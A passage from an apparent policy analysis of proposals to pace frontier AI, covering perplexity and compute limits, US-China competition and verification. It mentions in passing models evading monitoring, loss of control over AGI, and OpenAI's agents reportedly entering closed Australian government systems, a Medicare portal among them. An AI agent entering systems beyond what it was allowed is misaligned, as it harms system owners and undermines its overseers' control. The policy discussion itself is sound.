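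If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, so halving its speed would return it to roughly its pace in 2024 and 2025. That would be useful, but it wouldn't come close to halting progress. The estimate may also be too hopeful, because companies under a limit would move researchers and compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would then probably advance faster than it did in Ivanov's data.

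Kaplan has a different worry about that shift, which is that reinforcement learning may be more likely to teach models to behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on the first stage of training could therefore push companies towards a stage that may be more dangerous.

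Companies could also manipulate the score. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The first Z in the test text then makes its perplexity infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice this, but Kaplan thinks subtler changes to training could make the loss look worse with almost no downside.

Even honest companies will get different scores if they divide text into tokens differently. If the three-token phrase above is split into six tokens and the model still gives the whole phrase a probability of 1/64, its perplexity falls from 4 to 2 (the sixth root of 64), though the model predicts the phrase no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Measuring perplexity per character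 would remove this particular problem.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside body could fairly easily create shared test data (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They support a perplexity limit despite its faults, because companies could correct them over time and people would probably notice blatant cheating. But Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to judge disputes. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might also have to train a model further to see whether the developer had hidden some of the model's ability.

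### Limiting compute or automated research

Compute looks easier to limit than perplexity because it depends on physical chips that inspectors can count. But a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company limited to 10²⁶ operations could, after two years, train a model that would have needed 36 times as many at the start.

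Compute thresholds in existing law already miss some advanced models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models don't meet SB 53's definition of a frontier model, though the law still covers a company that has trained even one model above that threshold. The EU's lower threshold should cover more of them. A compute cap would need constant tightening, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it could even raise the risk if there are only a few developers.

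Limits on automated research target the recent acceleration more directly, since METR attributed most of it to help from AI, but they are harder to check. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and an inspector would have to decide whether a model fixing a bug in training software was doing capability research. Someone would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and therefore have to wait. Kaplan's proposal could help with this. In addition to perplexity, he wants developers to track their finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

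A law could also cap the share of compute that a company uses for capability research, which is close to the common rule in Gan's model. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost any such limit creates an overhang, or unused progress that companies could exploit quickly if the limit ended.

| Limit | Main way around it | What builds up in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of new models | Improve models through reinforcement learning, or make the score look worse | Better training methods that nobody has used yet |
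| Compute for each training run | Use more efficient methods | Spare computing power |
| Compute for capability research | Label the research as product or safety work | Computing power that could return to research |
| A wait before new models help with research | Keep using older models, or deny that the new one is much better | Capable models ready to start work |

An overhang is especially dangerous if a company breaks the agreement or a thief steals the unused methods, because either could catch up with the old trend very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary limit is worthwhile unless the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would prefer to limit research into better pretraining methods as well, so that fewer unused methods accumulate.

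A waiting period combined with a cap on research compute seems the best of these options for slowing recursive self-improvement. Evaluators could use perplexity as a cross-check, since they could tell from a sudden fall in a company's loss that its research had not slowed as much as it claimed. These measures all depend on evaluators inside the companies with enough access to check, so a speed limit would probably have to come with or after a law on embedded evaluators.

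### Would the leading companies be protecting themselves?

David Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture has a reasonable basis, because audits and evaluators cost a newcomer nearly as much as they cost Anthropic, which has far more money and already does much of the work they involve. Amodei acknowledges that critics have for years accused the company of capture.

The state laws partly answer this by placing most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A speed limit would also hurt the leader more than its followers, because the leader would have to stop first while the others could keep going until they caught up. But a limit would protect the leaders as a group from a newcomer with a better method, and they could all save money on the next model. Sacks would have a stronger case against a limit that never loosened than against one tied to a specific milestone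 in monitoring.

Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports criticism of OpenAI's policy ideas in April. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked some of the proposals, including auditing and incident reporting, but pointed to OpenAI executives' role in Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly rules. Brockman was one of its major donors. Seven months later he co-wrote the proposal for limits on superintelligence. Anthropic's leaked bill also fits this kind of capture better than the kind Sacks describes, since its safeguards were weaker than those the company had publicly asked for. This is a reason to have people outside the industry write the law, but not a reason to go without one.

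### Is law too slow?

Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In the years Congress may need to act, he writes, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". State laws can be slow too. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but its audits don't start until 2028. A statutory threshold, like California's 10²⁶ operations, can be out of date within a year of taking effect.

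Legislators can partly avoid this by writing the duty into the law and letting an agency set and revise the numbers. Companies could also agree on a standard first, which the government could then make compulsory. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

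Politics is a bigger obstacle than drafting. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate on safety. Unless Trump changes his mind, a federal speed limit looks unlikely before the next president takes office in January 2029, and much of what Amodei fears could happen before then.

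### What would a delay cost?

Delaying AI would harm people if it can do what its developers hope. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever expected "astonishing" growth and improvements in the quality of life. They also thought stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, because building it gets cheaper every year.

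Their second point is stronger against a permanent ban than against pacing. For now, a speed limit would have to cover only a handful of companies with enormous data centres. But the same falling costs would make the limit harder to enforce the longer it lasted, so governments shouldn't expect it to hold indefinitely.

How much benefit would be lost depends on the kind of limit. Under any of them, people could keep using existing models, which may have many untried uses. In medicine, drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in trials and approval, according to Amodei, who thinks AI could safely shorten some of those steps. Saving a year there could make up for a year's delay in AI. A perplexity limit would keep better models from patients and scientists for as long as it lasted. A waiting period would deprive them of less, because a laboratory could use a new model to look for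 drugs while its developer waited to use it to build the next one.

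## Does competition between countries rule out slowing down?

An American limit on the pace of AI development would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not their Chinese rivals. Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause because China won't, and he believes losing the lead would be the greater danger. Axios quoted him as saying that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he also said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins.

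Someone could accept every warning about AI and still agree with Bessent. If China builds the same systems anyway, a slower United States would face the same risk of losing control of AI, plus the risk of Chinese domination. For this to rule out slowing down, four things have to be true:

- Being ahead in AI brings decisive power over other countries.
- China is racing for that power and would continue if the United States slowed down.
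- The American lead is so small that slowing down would lose it.
- Neither country could check whether the other was holding back.

### Is a lead decisive?

Many American policymakers believe that whoever reaches AGI first wins, because the winner will use it for strategic gain, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country may lead in only some capabilities, or only briefly. It is also unclear how a slightly better model would bring military domination, since power depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies too. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to outweigh all of these.

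The best reply is that AI now speeds up AI research, so a small lead could grow quickly. If the leader's research runs twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead represents a year of progress at the old pace. But this speedup is also why Amodei wants to slow down. It could make a lead decisive, but it would also leave developers less time to learn how to control what they build.

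### Would China keep racing?

The Chinese government rejected the September calls for a slowdown. The foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

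However, the same essay called for Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. China's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries. Singer thinks China's position may change if Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Chinese officials have been more positive about shared rules. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together on AI development and governance, according to the Chinese news report *美财长大放厥词* (观察者网, 2026). In speeches in November, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

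Such statements are weak evidence of what Chinese developers would do, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the leader. Bessent similarly said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. If he is right, the United States should negotiate while it still leads, because China may lose interest in a deal once that lead is gone.

### How far behind is China?

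Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States leads China in AI research by a few months. The lead in computing power is much larger. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

Anthropic says Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. But if Chinese progress does depend partly on copying, a slowdown by leading American developers would leave Chinese developers with less to copy and slow them down somewhat too.

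A lead is also fragile if rivals can copy or steal it. Parrack calls it "functionally illusory" if China could steal the models or the secrets of how developers train them. Racing leaves American developers less time to secure both against state hackers.

Chinese companies also release models that anyone can download. No government can recall these models, and users can remove their safeguards. American conditions on releasing a model therefore work only until a downloadable model catches up. If that takes six months, withholding a model that is good at hacking still gives defenders six months to repair their software.

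Downloadable models also create a loophole in limits on training. An American company could improve a Chinese model instead of training its own, so an American limit would have to cover further training of other developers' models. It still would not apply to companies abroad. But releasing a model that is months behind doesn't advance the frontier, so a limit on the leading developers could still delay the most dangerous systems.

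### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei rejects a pause partly because, as he said in November, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September, he argued that coordinated pacing could give developers more time without sacrificing the American lead. This implies that if China doesn't slow down too, democracies can delay by no more than their lead before China catches up.

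Suppose the United States is six months ahead of a rival country and both would progress equally fast at full speed. If only American developers slow to 75% of that speed, they lose a quarter of a month of their lead every month, so the lead lasts two years. At the end of those two years, American AI is six months behind where it would have been at full speed.

| American speed | Chinese speed | How long the lead lasts | Total American delay by then |
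|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 24 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 90% | 40 months | 10 months |
| 75% | 75% | Indefinitely | Grows by 3 months a year |

If China continues at full speed, the total delay available to the United States equals its original lead, however it spreads that delay out. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. A lead of a few months can't provide that unless China also slows down or American developers have some other advantage.

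Parrack thinks compute is that advantage. With 3.5 times as much compute, a developer might do research about 1.9 times as fast as a rival with equally capable AI. The speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, rather than 3.5, because each additional computer helps less than the last. The American developer could match its rival's pace with 29% of its own compute. If it used 57%, twice as much as its rival has, it would progress about 1.4 times as fast and have the rest left for safety, security and customers.

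The United States could also run far more AI than China even if their models were equally good. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States used the same amount of compute for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else. That weakens the claim that losing a small lead in model quality would be decisive.

This is promising, but Parrack calls the analysis preliminary. If American developers could already do research almost twice as fast, their lead should be growing, but Anthropic says it is shrinking. Distillation may explain the discrepancy, or compute may matter more as AI takes over more of the research. China could also pool its compute in one project. If four American companies shared their country's compute equally, each would still have 2.25 times as much as that project, so the American advantage would shrink but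 not disappear.

Slowing down may also lose the United States less time than it seems. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided some of those setbacks could delay the United States little or not at all. Bessent's argument is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but much weaker against a modest slowdown that uses the American advantage in compute.

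### Export controls

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Anthropic credits them, along with innovation in the United States and allied countries, for the democracies' lead in compute. If the controls slow China down, American developers can slow down too without losing their lead, as in the last row of the table.

Washington has applied the controls inconsistently. It made an exception for Nvidia's H200 chip. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Chinese commentators expect tighter controls to push China towards making its own chips, according to Asia Times. If the commentators are right, the controls will gradually become less useful, even if they gain time now.

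The controls also make it harder to get China to agree to a slowdown. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, said that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but also wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiang called the proposal hostile, which is understandable, because Amodei would hold China back and then ask it to accept a limit while it was still behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader lets its rival catch up before the two pace together.

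In a bargain like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, the United States could share medical or scientific advances with China in return for a verified limit on frontier training. Selling China more chips would be riskier, because China could use them to catch up if the agreement failed.

### Could anyone win safely?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argues that nobody can safely win a race to AGI. The winner of an ordinary arms race controls the weapon, but if nobody knows how to control AGI, it makes no difference which country builds it first, and China has as much reason to hold back as the United States. Tegmark thinks this applies even to someone who considers a permanent dictatorship much more likely than human extinction, as long as there is no convincing plan for controlling AGI.

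He would have both countries develop powerful AI tools, with companies required to show that the tools are controllable, just as aircraft makers must show that their planes are safe. Nuclear deterrence would still discourage each country from trying to conquer the other. One objection is that people could use even a controllable tool to help build an uncontrollable successor, so the safety standards would have to limit what such tools may do.

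Tegmark's argument is very strong if AGI would almost certainly escape control. If the risk is smaller, the choice depends on how bad a Chinese win would be. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of losing control of AI and pacing carries a 10% chance. If people keep control, China wins 10% of the time when the United States races and 30% of the time when it paces. Losing control counts as a harm of 1, and a Chinese win counts as a harm of h.

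- The expected harm from racing is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × h, or 0.2 + 0.08h.
- The expected harm from pacing is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × h, or 0.1 + 0.27h.

On these invented numbers, pacing is better if h is below about 0.53, so a person should support racing only if they think a Chinese win would be more than about half as bad as losing control of AI. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter suggests he would set h high. But to justify racing, he would also have to show that pacing makes a Chinese win much more likely, and the American advantage in compute makes that less plausible.

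### Verification and deterrence

Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. Large data centres are probably the easiest thing for one country to check in another, because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder, since the same data centre can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. Embedded evaluators could see more, but rival governments would have to let each other's inspectors, or neutral ones, into some of their most sensitive companies.

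The United States' lead gives it some protection against cheating, so verification doesn't have to be perfect. If both countries agreed to run at 75% speed and China secretly ran at 100%, the United States would lose three months of its lead after a year of undetected cheating. It could then return to full speed while still ahead. Inspections that reliably caught cheating within a few months might be good enough, unless AI research had sped up so much that a few months were decisive. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also argues that a slowdown requires serious efforts to ensure that China reciprocates.

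The threat of sabotage could discourage countries from racing ahead, even without trust or a treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each country expects its rivals to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for AI dominance. Rivals might start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres.

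Deterrence requires a government to spot a dangerous project in time, and progress in training methods is much harder to spot than a new data centre. A government might also mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance, or a software failure for sabotage, and start a war by accident. Deterrence therefore needs reliable communication between governments and some of the same information that a treaty would need.

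### The hotline and what followed

Before Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the two governments to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development. It did not expect a treaty.

China and the United States agreed to create an AI Dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The dialogue's next exchange is due in November. The two countries' militaries agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The ministry's list includes no limit on AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought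 the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The hotline could realistically help when one country's AI agents break into another country's systems. Parrack notes that OpenAI's agents entered Australian systems over the summer, including a Medicare statistics portal that is closed to the public. If American agents got into a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing might suspect an attack by the United States, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the hotline can't help until somebody knows what has happened, and it would not have helped OpenAI notice the attack on Hugging Face any sooner.

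Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By 2 October, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

Talks continued anyway. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not explain what these would be. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use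 AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw this as a test of the two countries' fragile détente. The exchange on testing may prove more useful than the vaguer promise of guardrails, because neither government could rely on the other to keep to a limit without tests they both trusted.
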